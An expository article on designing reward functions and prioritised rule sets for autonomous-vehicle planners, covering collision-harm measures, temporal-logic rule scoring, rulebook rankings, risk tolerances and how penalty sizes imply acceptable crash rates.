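To charge more for a faster crash, one penalty in the review by Abouelazm and colleagues uses the car's speed v on impact:

r = −x · (v² + 0.5)

Here x scales the penalty, and the 0.5 means that even a collision at standstill is penalised. The penalty for a collision at 15 m/s is about 50 times the penalty at 2 m/s. Like kinetic energy, the speed term grows with the square of speed.

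The formula uses only the car's own speed, which can be misleading. A car travelling at 30 m/s that taps another travelling at 28 m/s receives a penalty of about 900x, although the impact is slight. The speed of one vehicle relative to the other is a better guide, and Wang and colleagues cite studies that link it strongly to how badly drivers are injured. They define the harm to vehicle i in a collision with vehicle j as

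Hᵢ = mⱼ / (mᵢ + mⱼ) · Δv²

where m is a vehicle's mass and Δv is the relative speed. If a one-tonne car and a four-tonne lorry collide at a relative speed of 10 m/s, the harm is 80 for the car and 20 for the lorry. The two harms always add up to Δv², so the masses affect only how the vehicles share the total.

Which collision a vehicle chooses can therefore depend on whose harm the reward function counts. Suppose a two-tonne car must hit either a one-tonne car or a four-tonne lorry, at the same relative speed. If only its own harm is penalised, it will hit the smaller car, because its harm is then one third of Δv² instead of two thirds. If total harm is penalised, both collisions receive the same penalty.

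Wang and colleagues tested a reward based on total harm in simulated emergency stops. Three heavy vehicles follow one another at 18 to 22 m/s, 5 to 10 metres apart. The first brakes as hard as it can, and the last does the same after a short delay. The middle vehicle receives the positions, speeds and braking capacities of the other two by radio and adjusts its braking. Its reward includes penalties for harm, collision risk and jerk, and a bonus for finishing without a collision.

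The researchers compared four strategies in 10,000 random scenarios. The two learned strategies used different training algorithms, and both switched to a formula for constant braking whenever the formula predicted less harm.

| Strategy for the middle vehicle | Scenarios with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Constant braking chosen by formula | 85.2% | 9.9 |
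| Learned with SAC | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Learned with PPO | 59.7% | 5.6 |

Full braking did worst because the middle vehicle had stronger brakes than the last vehicle and began braking sooner, so the last vehicle ran into it at speed. In one scenario, the PPO policy accelerated briefly before braking hard. A fixed penalty on hard braking would not account for this, since the best moment to brake depends on the vehicle behind.

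In another test of 5,000 scenarios, the researchers used a policy whose training they had stopped early, without the formula as a fallback. It collided in 74.7% of scenarios, compared with 85.3% for the formula, but its average harm was higher, at 12.2 against 9.9. Ranking the two by a binary collision label would therefore favour the one that caused more harm on average.

The learned strategies may have a smaller advantage in ordinary traffic. Wang and colleagues chose short gaps because they expected learning to help most there, and they judged the strategies by the same kind of harm they had trained the strategies to reduce. All the scenarios took place on a straight road, where the middle vehicle couldn't steer away.

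A designer could also convert impact speed into the probability that someone dies or suffers a serious injury. Unlike Δv², a probability cannot exceed 1, so this penalty levels off at speeds where death is almost certain. The conversion needs different curves for different people, because the same impact does far more damage to a pedestrian than to a car occupant wearing a seat belt. Some of the rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed distinguish more crudely, setting a different penalty for each type of road user.

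A well-known objection to grading collisions by victim is that it can put people who take precautions at greater risk. Suppose a car can't avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, and the one with a helmet has a 20% chance of dying while the one without has a 40% chance. A car that minimises expected deaths will hit the rider with the helmet. Riders who knew this would have less reason to wear helmets.

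A designer could respond by grading collisions only by relative speed. The penalty would then strongly favour braking for either rider, without favouring a collision with one over the other. This is fairer to the rider with the helmet but leads to more deaths. If the car hit each rider equally often, a hundred such crashes would cause 30 deaths on average, compared with 20 if it always hit the one with the helmet. The fairness objection seems weaker when the choice is between a pedestrian and another car, since few people would think it unfair to steer towards a car's steel body instead of a person on foot. Even so, the passengers in the other car would bear a risk that they had done nothing to create.

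### Missing and double-counted harms

If a reward function leaves out a harm, the policy will cause any amount of it for the slightest gain in something the function does count. For example, a policy rewarded for progress but not for comfort will brake late and hard at every junction if doing so saves half a second each time without causing more collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues found that driving rewards also consistently leave out economic costs such as fuel.

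Listing everyone the car can affect helps designers find missing harms, but the list is unlikely to be complete. Knox and colleagues mention a proposal to add a general penalty for the car's impact on its surroundings, which might cover harms that designers left off the list. They warn that such a penalty can have the same problems as reward shaping, because it may also discourage useful behaviour.

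A designer can also penalise the same harm twice. Knox and colleagues describe a reward function with one penalty for collisions and another for the car's repair costs. Both include damage to the car. The designer can't solve this by dropping one of them, because only the collision penalty covers injuries and damage to other people's property, and only the repair penalty covers everyday wear.

Counting damage twice can change what the car does. Suppose it must either scrape a wall, causing $1,000 of damage to its own side, or knock over a parked scooter, causing $1,500 of damage to the scooter and none to itself. If the collision penalty counts all damage and the repair penalty counts the car's own damage again, the total penalty is $2,000 for the wall and $1,500 for the scooter. The car therefore hits the scooter, even though scraping the wall would do less damage.

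Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and damage to the car, then removing the last part because the repair penalty already covers it. Penalties for milder events can easily overlap in the same way. When the van pulls out, a TTC penalty and a hard-braking penalty may both penalise the car for noticing it late. A designer who wants both terms can keep the TTC penalty for late detection and reduce the braking penalty until it reflects only the discomfort of the stop.

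## Writing driving rules that measure and rank violations

After choosing what to penalise, a designer has to define each item precisely enough for software to evaluate it. "Keep a safe distance" doesn't specify how far, from which vehicles or for how long, or how much worse it is to be five metres too close than one. A usable rule has a condition that a trajectory either meets or breaks, and a violation score that measures how badly the trajectory breaks it. The designer also has to decide which rules take priority when a car can't follow them all.

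### One rule as a verdict and as a margin

Engineers often write driving rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, such as a car's speed. The simplest STL statements compare a quantity with a threshold at one moment, and operators extend them over time. The operator G ("globally") requires a statement to hold at every moment of an interval, while F ("eventually") requires it to hold at least once. "Always keep more than D metres from the vehicle ahead" becomes

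G₍₀,T₎ (d(t) > D)

where d(t) is the gap at time t and the interval runs from the start of the trip to its end at time T.

Suppose D is 10 metres and the gap, measured once a second, is 14, 12, 9, 7 and 11 metres. The statement is false because the gap drops below 10 metres. It would also be false if the gap had dipped to 9.9 metres once or stayed at half a metre for the whole trip.

Robustness replaces this verdict with a margin. At each moment the margin is d(t) − D, which here gives 4, 2, −1, −3 and 1. Because "always" fails if a single moment fails, the robustness of the whole statement is the smallest of these:

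ρ = min over t of (d(t) − D) = −3

A positive value means the rule holds, a negative value means it fails, and the size shows by how much. For F, the robustness is the largest margin over time, since the statement only has to hold at one moment. For two statements joined by "and", it is the smaller of their two margins, and "not" reverses the sign.

These few operations also cover more complicated rules. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) includes a rule that a car must stop at a stop sign for at least one second before driving on. A designer can write this by putting one operator inside another, to require that there is some moment after which the car stays stationary for a full second.

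The robustness of an "always" rule depends only on the worst moment. Being 3 metres too close gives −3 whether it lasts a second or ten minutes. The gap can't shrink below zero, so the robustness of the distance rule can't fall below −10, and a gentle touch scores the same as a violent crash. Collisions therefore need a rule with a different measure.

### Comparing metres with metres per second squared

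Margins keep the units of whatever they measure, which causes trouble when a designer combines two rules. Suppose a second rule limits braking to 3 m/s², and a car is approaching slower traffic. It can slow gently and end up 2 metres too close, or brake at 5.5 m/s² and keep the full gap. If the designer joins the rules with "and", the robustness is −2 for the gentle option and −2.5 for the hard one, so the gentle option ranks higher. If the designer measures braking in g instead, as Tesla does, −2.5 becomes about −0.25 and the hard option ranks higher, although the car's options are the same.

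The designer therefore has to scale the margins before comparing them. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, divide each violation by a reference value, usually the largest violation they consider possible. Their score for being too close to a pedestrian at one moment is

[max(0, (d₁ + ηv − d) / (d₁ + ηv_max))]²

where d is the distance to the pedestrian, v is the car's speed and v_max is its top speed. The required distance, d₁ + ηv, grows with speed. If d₁ is 1 metre, η is 0.1 seconds and v_max is 30 m/s, a car travelling at 10 m/s should stay 2 metres away. Passing at 1 metre scores (1/4)², or about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

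Veer and colleagues use the S-shaped function tanh(ρ/s) to map any margin ρ into the range from −1 to 1. They found it straightforward to choose the constant s to suit the range of the raw margins.

Scaling removes the units, but the choice of scale can still affect which violation looks worse. The 2-metre shortfall becomes −0.38 with s = 5 metres and −0.10 with s = 20 metres. If the designer scales braking with s = 10 m/s², the excess of 2.5 m/s² becomes −0.24, so the shortfall looks worse than the braking at the first scale and less bad at the second. Dividing by the largest possible violation also involves a judgement, because it treats the worst case of every rule as equally bad. Xiao and colleagues give a score of 1 both to crawling at the vehicle's minimum speed and to touching a pedestrian at top speed. They avoid comparing the two by ranking pedestrian clearance far above minimum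 speed and comparing scores only between rules of equal rank.

### Nineteen rules and their scores

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) use a much longer list in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for testing driving systems in simulation. They collected 19 rules from earlier work and, for each one, wrote a program that takes a simulated trip and returns a violation score. The table describes some of the rules.

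| Rule | Violation score |
|---|---|
| No collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | Kinetic energy the car loses plus kinetic energy the person gains |
| Stay in the drivable area | Area of the car that is outside, plus its squared distance from the drivable area, at the worst moment |
| Stay on the correct side of the road | Area of the car on the wrong side, added up over time |
| Keep clear of vehicles ahead | Largest shortfall in distance |
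| Obey the speed limit | Square of the largest excess speed |
| Keep to the lane | Number of time steps in which any part of the car is outside its lane |

The drivable-area score shows why a direct translation from STL can fall short. The area of the car beyond the road edge is a natural measure while the car is partly off the road, but it stops growing once the whole car has left. A car one metre into a field would then score the same as one fifty metres in, so Chang and colleagues added the squared distance to tell them apart.

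Some of the rules have no threshold and only give a quantity to minimise. The lane-centring rule adds up the car's distance from the middle of its lane. The three comfort rules add up acceleration along the road, acceleration to the side, and changes in acceleration, respectively. A designer can turn any of these into a true-or-false rule by setting a limit, such as 3 m/s² for braking.

Adding up acceleration along the road is a poor way to discourage hard braking, because the total depends on how much speed the car loses, not how abruptly it loses it. At ten time steps a second, a stop from 15 m/s scores 150 whether the car brakes at 1.5 m/s² for ten seconds or at 7.5 m/s² for two. The rule on changes in acceleration gives these stops scores of 3 and 15, because the car's deceleration has to rise to its peak and fall back to zero. A designer who kept the acceleration rule and dropped the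 other as redundant would unknowingly remove the penalty on hard braking.

### How wording changes a preference

For clearance from other vehicles, Chang and colleagues tried two scores, the largest shortfall during a trip and the sum of all the shortfalls. The two scores can rank the same trips in opposite orders. Suppose the required gap is 10 metres. On trip A, the gap drops to 6 metres for a single time step and is otherwise long enough. On trip B, it stays at 9 metres for ten time steps. The largest shortfall is 4 metres on trip A and 1 metre on trip B, so trip B ranks better on the first score. The shortfalls add up to 4 metres on trip A and 10 metres on trip B, so trip A ranks better on the second.

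| | Largest shortfall | Sum of shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| Trip A: 4 metres short, once | 4 | 4 |
| Trip B: 1 metre short, ten times | 1 | 10 |
| Better trip | B | A |

Both scores are wrong in some cases. The maximum gives B the same score whether it is slightly too close for one second or for an hour. The sum gives the same score to one second at 9 metres and a tenth of a second at zero distance, when the cars are touching, so it needs a separate rule for collisions.

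A scoring rule also has to combine values for several road users. Xiao and colleagues take the worst moment for each pedestrian, average those values across the scene and take the square root. If the only pedestrian in the scene has a value of 0.04, the score is 0.2. If three more pedestrians are standing at a safe distance, the score for the same close pass falls to 0.1. A developer comparing different streets would therefore see lower scores for similar close passes where more pedestrians are at a safe distance. Choosing between two trajectories in one scene isn't affected, because the number of pedestrians is the same.

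To test how much such details matter, Chang and colleagues changed the wording of their rules and compared the results with people's choices between pairs of trajectories in the existing Reasonable Crowd dataset. They counted how often the preferred trajectory changed and how often a different rule decided the comparison.

| Wording | Agreement with people | Preferences changed | Deciding rules changed |
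|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.0% | – | – |
| Clearance as a sum instead of a maximum | 80.9% | 6 | 1 |
| "Ahead", "left" and "right" by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.6% | 23 | 251 |
| Only the car's centre has to be on the correct side of the road | 79.0% | 69 | 171 |

Switching from the maximum to the sum changed almost nothing, so reversals like the one between trips A and B were rare in this dataset. The definition of "ahead" had a much larger effect. On a bend, a parked car may be straight in front of the vehicle but far from the path it will take. Judging by heading instead of path changed which rule decided 251 comparisons, but it changed only 23 preferences and raised agreement by less than one percentage point.

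These wordings give different reasons for a choice but match people's choices about equally well, so agreement with people can't settle which wording is right. The different reasons may still lead to different choices in traffic that the dataset doesn't contain. To choose a wording, a developer needs scenes on which the wordings disagree and a view of what the car should do in each. The test also left out the rules on progress and comfort because of dataset limitations, so it doesn't help with wording a hard-braking rule.

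### Ranking the rules

A car stuck behind an obstacle may have to choose between leaving its lane and passing too close. The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues handle such conflicts with a priority order. Each rule gives every trajectory a violation score of zero or more. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less.

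If the rules are ranked in a single order from most to least important, the planner follows strict priority. It compares two trajectories on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie, much as alphabetical order compares words letter by letter.

A rulebook doesn't have to form a single line, however. In one of the examples from Censi and colleagues, a car has four ways to deal with an obstacle in its lane:

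| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| c: go round it | No | Yes | No |
| d: go round it by a longer path | No | Yes | No |

Not being blocked has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance come in between and are not ranked against each other. Trajectory a is then the worst, and c ranks above d because it is shorter. But b and c are incomparable, because each breaks a rule that the other satisfies and the rulebook doesn't rank those two rules.

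Trajectories b and c are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. If they were equally good, making c slightly shorter would make it the better choice. But they break rules that have no set order between them, and path length ranks too low to make up for a breach of either. Censi and colleagues regard this missing order as useful freedom, because a regulator can publish a minimal rulebook and leave the rest to each country or manufacturer. The car still has to choose a trajectory, so a developer fills in the missing priorities before it drives. Ranking lane keeping above clearance makes b the best trajectory, while the opposite order makes c the best.

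A developer can also give two rules the same rank and merge them into one weighted sum. Censi and colleagues do this for a car that has to change lanes near a junction, combining a penalty for changing lanes too late with a penalty for turning sharply. Changing the weight on sharp turning changes the car's path. A rulebook therefore needs no weights between ranks, but the developer still has to choose weights for rules merged within a rank.

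### Priorities in groups

Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. When they wrote their paper, the self-driving company nuTonomy used about 15 in its cars.

Ranking so many rules pair by pair is impractical. Chang and colleagues note that even their 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, so they sort the rules into seven groups and rank the groups, which can be put in a line in only 5,040 ways. Their default order begins with safety-critical rules such as avoiding collisions, followed by rules about road structure, such as staying on the correct side. Passenger comfort, which includes braking, is in one of the two lowest groups. A designer can adapt the rulebook by moving a whole group. For example, progress might outrank the rules about road structure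 for an ambulance on duty, so that the ambulance can drive against traffic.

Splitting a rule in two can matter as much as ranking it. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 m/s when two oncoming vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane. The car can't stop in time. With a single collision rule that measures impact speed, the planner swerves into the opposite lane, where the car has more room to slow down before impact. Censi and colleagues then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding other collisions. With the split rule, the planner stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher expected speed. Under strict priority, no reduction in impact speed would justify an at-fault collision.

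Responsibility matters for milder rules too. In one scene that Chang and colleagues examined, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. Their default rulebook ranks a sudden manoeuvre to restore the clearance above holding course, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. The clearance score measures how small the gap is, but not who closed it. Chang and colleagues matched people's preferences better by ranking predictable driving above clearance in that scene, and they suggest that future rules could distinguish violations the car causes from those others cause.

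True-or-false rules are enough to rank actions. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) sorts ten true-or-false specifications into tiers, and each car favours the action that satisfies the most specifications in the highest tiers. Two actions that break the same specifications rank equally, however badly each one breaks them. That is less of a problem in the paper's setting than on a public road, because every vehicle follows the same protocol and always keeps enough room to brake to a stop.

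### A reward that keeps the ranking

In the worst case, a planner that searches for the best trajectory under a ranking of N rules has to solve a separate optimisation problem for each of the 2^N combinations of kept and broken rules. Veer and colleagues instead convert the ranking into a single reward, which a planner can maximise directly.

They number the rules from 1, the most important, to N. A trajectory that keeps every rule has rank 1, one that breaks only the least important rule has rank 2, and so on down to rank 2^N for a trajectory that breaks them all. A reward is rank-preserving if a trajectory with a better rank always earns more. Theirs is

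R = Σ [a^(N−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N], for i = 1, …, N

Here ρᵢ is the scaled robustness of rule i, and step(ρᵢ) is 1 if the trajectory keeps the rule and 0 if it breaks it. The constant a must be greater than 2, and each ρᵢ must lie between −a/2 and a/2. These limits ensure that the weight on each rule exceeds the combined weight of all the rules below it by enough that differences in robustness can't reverse the order. The second term is the average robustness, which breaks ties between trajectories of the same rank.

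An autonomous vehicle might have three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions, stay off the shoulder, and avoid hard braking. With a = 2.01, the value that Veer and colleagues used, the weights are 2.01³, 2.01² and 2.01, or about 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0. The table shows the reward, without the margin terms, for several outcomes when a vehicle ahead stops suddenly.

| Outcome | Rules broken | Reward |
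|---|---|---|
| Smooth stop | None | 14.2 |
| Hard braking in the lane | Hard braking | 12.2 |
| Swerve onto the shoulder | Shoulder | 10.1 |
| Collision without hard braking | Collision | 6.1 |
| Collision after hard braking | Collision, hard braking | 4.0 |

The first four rows are in a sensible order. The last shows a serious problem, because braking hard before an unavoidable collision lowers the reward, even if it removes most of the impact speed. The step function records only whether a collision happens, and the margin terms are too small to offset the lost reward. Uber's rule for emergency braking had a similar flaw. Strict priority with graded scores avoids this problem. If the collision rule measures kinetic energy, the slower crash scores better on the top rule, so comfort doesn't affect the choice. A designer who wants to keep the reward of Veer and colleagues could add further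 rules, such as "no collision above 5 m/s", and rank them above hard braking.

Veer and colleagues tested their planner in simulation with six rules, covering collisions, lane lines, alignment with the lane and speed. When the car approached a stationary vehicle too fast to stop, it crossed the dashed line into the next lane, or moved onto the shoulder if another vehicle occupied that lane. When it was slow enough to stop, it did so, breaking the minimum-speed rule. The same settings worked in every scene, and each plan took about a tenth of a second. The tests covered only a handful of scenes, and the planner knew the other vehicles' movements in advance, so the results show that the conversion works but not how well it would handle real traffic.

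The planner in these tests first picks the best of 7,776 rough trajectories and then improves it by following the slope of the reward. A step function has no useful slope, so Veer and colleagues replace it with a steep S-shaped curve, sigmoid(cρᵢ). With this change, the guarantee about ranking no longer holds exactly.

For example, with c = 30, the value they use to illustrate the curve, a trajectory that satisfies the collision rule by a scaled margin of 0.05 gets 6.6 of the 8.1 points for that rule. If it clearly breaks the other two rules, its total before the margin terms is 6.6. A trajectory that breaks the collision rule by 0.05 and comfortably satisfies the other two gets 1.5 + 4.0 + 2.0 = 7.5, so it scores higher despite its worse rank. A larger c narrows the range in which this can happen but makes the slope harder to follow.

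### The same ranking under risk

Veer and colleagues assume that the planner knows how the scene will unfold, and they leave uncertainty to future work. The following calculation, which isn't in their paper, suggests that it would be dangerous to use their reward in reinforcement learning, where a policy maximises its expected return.

Suppose the car can brake hard, which certainly prevents a collision, or it can hold its speed and collide with probability p. Braking earns 12.2. Holding speed earns 14.2 if nothing happens and 6.1 if the car crashes, so its expected reward is 14.2 − 8.1p. The two are equal when

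p = 2.01 / 2.01³ = 1 / 2.01² ≈ 0.25

A planner that maximised the expected value of this reward would therefore accept about a 25% chance of a collision to avoid one certain hard brake, and about a 50% chance to stay off the shoulder. These figures ignore the margin terms, which can shift them considerably. With three margins between −1 and 1, their average can change by almost as much as the whole weight on hard braking.

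The 25% comes from the choice of a, which the ranking doesn't determine. Any a above 2 preserves the ranking, and with a = 100 the car would brake for any risk above 0.01%. The acceptable risk also depends on the number of rules. If the designer added a rule about dashed lines and ranked it between the shoulder and hard-braking rules, the acceptable risk would fall from 25% to 12%. If hard braking were a seventh rule below the six that Veer and colleagues tested, it would fall to 1.5%. A designer could make the car more cautious about collisions by adding rules about lane markings, which have nothing to do with how bad a collision is.

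Strict priority on the probability of a collision errs in the opposite direction. Suppose the chance of a collision is 0.00100% if the car slows gently and 0.00099% if it brakes hard. Strict priority requires braking hard every time, which would prevent an average of one collision per ten million hard brakes. No value of a gives this behaviour, because with any finite weight some risks are small enough to accept.

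Lower-priority rules would also hardly ever matter, because two probabilities are almost never equal. If the planner estimates them by simulating 10,000 futures, one trajectory might crash in three and another in four. That difference could easily be due to chance, yet under strict priority it would override every rule about comfort, progress and lane keeping.

### Tolerances

The usual fix is to ignore small differences. Most violation scores already do this to some extent. For example, a rule that requires a 10-metre gap scores zero at both 11 and 30 metres, so the choice between them can depend on the next rule.

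Xiao and colleagues found cases where this wasn't enough, even without uncertainty. In one scene, their method made the car stop behind a parked vehicle and stay there, because stopping broke only the lowest-ranked rule, which set a minimum speed. They considered this possibly undesirable and relaxed the lane-keeping rule by hand. The car then drove round the parked vehicle with a lane-keeping violation of only 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tolerance of 0.06 on that rule would probably have had the same effect.

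Xiao and colleagues also used rule rankings to pass or fail finished trajectories. A trajectory fails if their method can find a better one, however slight the improvement. One candidate had violation scores of 0.025 for lane keeping and 0.01 for clearance from moving vehicles. It failed because an alternative kept the full clearance, even though the alternative's violation score for minimum speed was 0.742. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure could fail too many trajectories in practice, and they propose a "provisional pass" that would trigger further investigation.

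Tolerances have to be defined carefully. Suppose a designer treats two collision probabilities as equal if they differ by no more than 0.05 percentage points and prefers gentler braking when they are equal. A car has three options:

| Option | Chance of a collision | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10% | 6 m/s² |
| B | 0.14% | 4 m/s² |
| C | 0.18% | 2 m/s² |

B beats A because their risks count as equal and B is gentler. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because A's risk is 0.08 points lower. Every option loses to another, so the planner has no best choice.

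One way to avoid this problem is to find the lowest available risk, keep every option within the tolerance of it, and pick the gentlest. The planner then keeps A and B and chooses B. The drawback is that the choice depends on options the car doesn't take. If A becomes impossible, perhaps because the road is wet, B now has the lowest risk, C falls within the tolerance, and the planner switches to C. The car would brake more gently because hard braking had become unavailable, even though B and C hadn't changed.

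Wongpiromsarn's method counts only the risk above a fixed threshold. This avoids both problems because each option's score is independent of the others. With a threshold of 0.05%, the car would accept a 0.04% chance of a collision to avoid braking even slightly. Above the threshold, though, strict priority still applies, so the car would brake as hard as necessary to reduce the chance of a collision from 0.07% to 0.06%.

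Small tolerated risks also add up. If a car took a 0.05% risk of collision at each of a thousand independent decisions, its chance of at least one collision would be about 39%. A planner that replans several times a second could make a thousand decisions within minutes, although risks that close together would mostly overlap. A designer can prevent the build-up by limiting the total risk per trip or per hour of driving, but then has to decide how the car should divide that limit among its decisions.

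## Setting the size of each penalty

A reward function that adds up its terms needs a size for each penalty, unlike a planner that follows strict priority. Most designers seem to find the sizes by trial and error. Knox and colleagues looked into how eight published driving rewards were designed and found that the researchers had always adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably. This can produce a car that looks sensible in the tested scenes while nobody knows how much risk the penalties lead it to accept, even though that risk is easy to calculate.

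### How many hard brakes equal one collision

Let a hard brake cost b and a collision cost C. If the car holds its speed, it will have a collision with probability p, and if it brakes hard, the probability falls to q. Holding speed has an expected penalty of pC, and braking has an expected penalty of b + qC. Braking is therefore better when

p − q > b/C

If a hard brake has a penalty of b and a collision has a penalty of C, one collision counts as much as C/b hard brakes. A hard brake is then justified only if it lowers the probability of a collision by more than b/C. With b = 1, that threshold is one in a hundred when C = 100 and one in a million when C = 1,000,000.

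Both values of C cause problems when a car detects something in the road that is probably a plastic bag but might be a person. If braking hard would certainly prevent a collision, a car with C = 100 still drives on when the chance of a person is 0.5%, so it hits someone in one of every 200 such encounters. With C = 1,000,000, the car brakes unless the chance is below one in a million. Perception software can rarely establish that a person is so unlikely, so the car would brake hard for a great many bags and shadows.

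With a very large C, the car still accounts for the traffic behind it, provided q includes the collisions that braking causes. If a hard brake adds a 0.2% chance that a lorry will hit the car from behind, and both kinds of collision cost C, braking is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of hitting a person by more than 0.2% + b/C. That threshold is 1.2% with C = 100 and about 0.2% with C = 1,000,000, so with the larger penalty the decision depends almost entirely on the two collision risks and very little on comfort.

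A designer can set the rate by asking how many hard brakes passengers should put up with to prevent one collision. More severe collisions justify more hard brakes, so each level of severity needs its own rate, and the designer can check the rates against each other. If preventing a bump at walking pace is worth 500 hard brakes and preventing a fatal crash is worth 10 million, then preventing one fatal crash is worth as much as preventing 20,000 bumps. If the designer finds that last figure absurd, one of the other two has to change.

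### The riskiest driving that still beats staying parked

Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole trips. They take a bad trajectory A, a middling one B and a good one C, and find the probability p at which B for certain scores the same as a gamble between the other two:

G(B) = p · G(C) + (1 − p) · G(A)

This p is the reward function's indifference point. The holiday lottery described earlier used a person's choices to find the numbers, whereas here the numbers already exist and the calculation shows what choices they imply. People can then judge whether the risk is acceptable.

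For driving, B is staying parked, C is arriving safely and A is crashing halfway. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) completed trips for every crash, and the crashed trip covers half its length, so

kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

In this example, a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip and loses 100 points if it crashes. Staying parked earns 0, arriving earns 10, and crashing halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95. If p is the probability of arriving, driving and parking have the same expected reward when 10p − 95(1 − p) = 0. This gives p ≈ 0.905, or 9.5 completed trips per crash, which is one crash per 100 km. The same distance follows from the penalty, because a car that earns 1 point per kilometre needs 100 km to earn back 100 points. If driving should beat parking only when the car crashes less than once per million kilometres, the penalty has to be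 a million.

The indifference point marks the worst driving that still scores higher than staying parked. A trained car may drive much better than that, because it gains 100 points for every crash it avoids. But it will also accept an extra crash if the change in driving that causes it earns more than 100 points elsewhere.

Knox and colleagues calculated this for nine rewards published between 2017 and 2020. None required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's in the United States. Their estimate for the drunk teenager started from police-reported crashes in that age group and multiplied the risk by 37, a published figure for drivers over a blood alcohol level of 0.08. This gives about one crash every 2,000 km, compared with about one every 75,000 km for a sober teenager. The strictest reward had an indifference point of 1.02 km per crash, about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash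 rate. Only one other reward had an indifference point, at 0.11 km per crash. The remaining seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a trip than to staying parked, although one was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Whether a penalty is large depends on what the car earns or loses by not driving, and on how often it chooses whether to drive. The strictest reward used the speed-based collision penalty described earlier, x · (v² + 0.5), with x = 1,000. Trips were about 40 metres long and the car averaged 1.35 m/s, so a typical collision deducted about 2,330 points. The car lost about 31 points for time and acceleration on a successful trip, and 120 points if it stayed parked for the full two-minute limit. A successful trip therefore scored 89 points better than staying parked, and driving remained the better choice as long as the car crashed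 less than once in every 26 trips. (The paper gives the return for a crash as −515.71, but the reward's terms give about −2,342, which is also the value that produces the 1.02 km figure.)

The comparison with human drivers is rough because police records leave out many minor bumps. Human crash rates also cover every kind of road, while the two rewards with indifference points were for junctions and other short, difficult stretches. These differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

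A common defence of small penalties is that large ones stop a car from learning. Early in training the car crashes constantly, so under a large penalty it correctly learns that it is better off parked, and it then gets no practice. A beginner that earns 1 point per kilometre and crashes every 50 km loses a net 50 points per crash if the penalty is 100, but gains 30 if the penalty is 20. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty size that allows practice depends on how well the car currently drives, while the harm of a crash doesn't. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Either way, the final reward reflects the real risk tolerance.

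### A newer reward with a separate cost for risk

More recent rewards can look just as lenient. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) gives +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle, −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and −15 for leaving the road. If only these end-of-trip rewards count and staying parked scores 0, a car that arrives on a fraction p of its trips and hits a pedestrian on the rest matches a parked car when 25p − 15(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.375. A car that hit a pedestrian on 60% of its trips and arrived on the rest would therefore still score above a parked one. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian is also the same as for leaving the road, so these terms give the car no reason to swerve onto an empty verge to avoid a pedestrian.

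The car also earns up to 0.7 points for each planned step at its desired speed. If a planned step lasts a tenth of a second, as the simulator's steps do, about two seconds of driving at that speed earns back the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. Much of the deterrent therefore has to come from the crash ending the run, because the car loses everything it would have earned afterwards. That deterrent is weakest near the end of a trip, when the car has few points left to earn.

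Li and Okhrin also calculate a cost, separate from the reward, based on the risk of each planned trajectory. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, which ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the speed, angle and masses involved. The cost combines the average risk across road users, the inequality between their risks, and the worst possible harm, however unlikely. A close pass at high speed therefore raises the cost even if nobody gets hurt, and a fast impact raises it more than a slow one. The fixed penalties don't account for close passes or impact speed. Training aims to keep the cost below a limit.

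### Pricing every harm in money

Weights are hard to choose partly because the reward terms have different units. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in a currency, so that the return is the expected net profit or loss to everyone the trip affects. Fuel and repairs already have prices, and governments have spent decades working out a monetary value for deaths.

That figure is the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* also gives comparable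 values for injuries.

Once a death has a price, the size of a collision penalty follows from the probability that the collision is fatal. Suppose passengers would pay $1 to avoid a hard brake, and hitting a pedestrian at a certain speed is fatal 10% of the time. Counting only deaths, that impact costs $1.42 million, so braking hard is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the impact by more than one in 1.42 million. If a slower impact is fatal 1% of the time, it costs $142,000 and the threshold is one in 142,000. The designer doesn't need to choose a separate weight for each speed. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1, the penalty of 100 in the 10 km example values a crash at $100, which is less than most repairs cost.

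Estimating what passengers would pay can also correct the reward for progress. At 1 point per kilometre, a car that always stops halfway earns the same average return as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second car for their own commutes, and most passengers would presumably pay very little to be left halfway.

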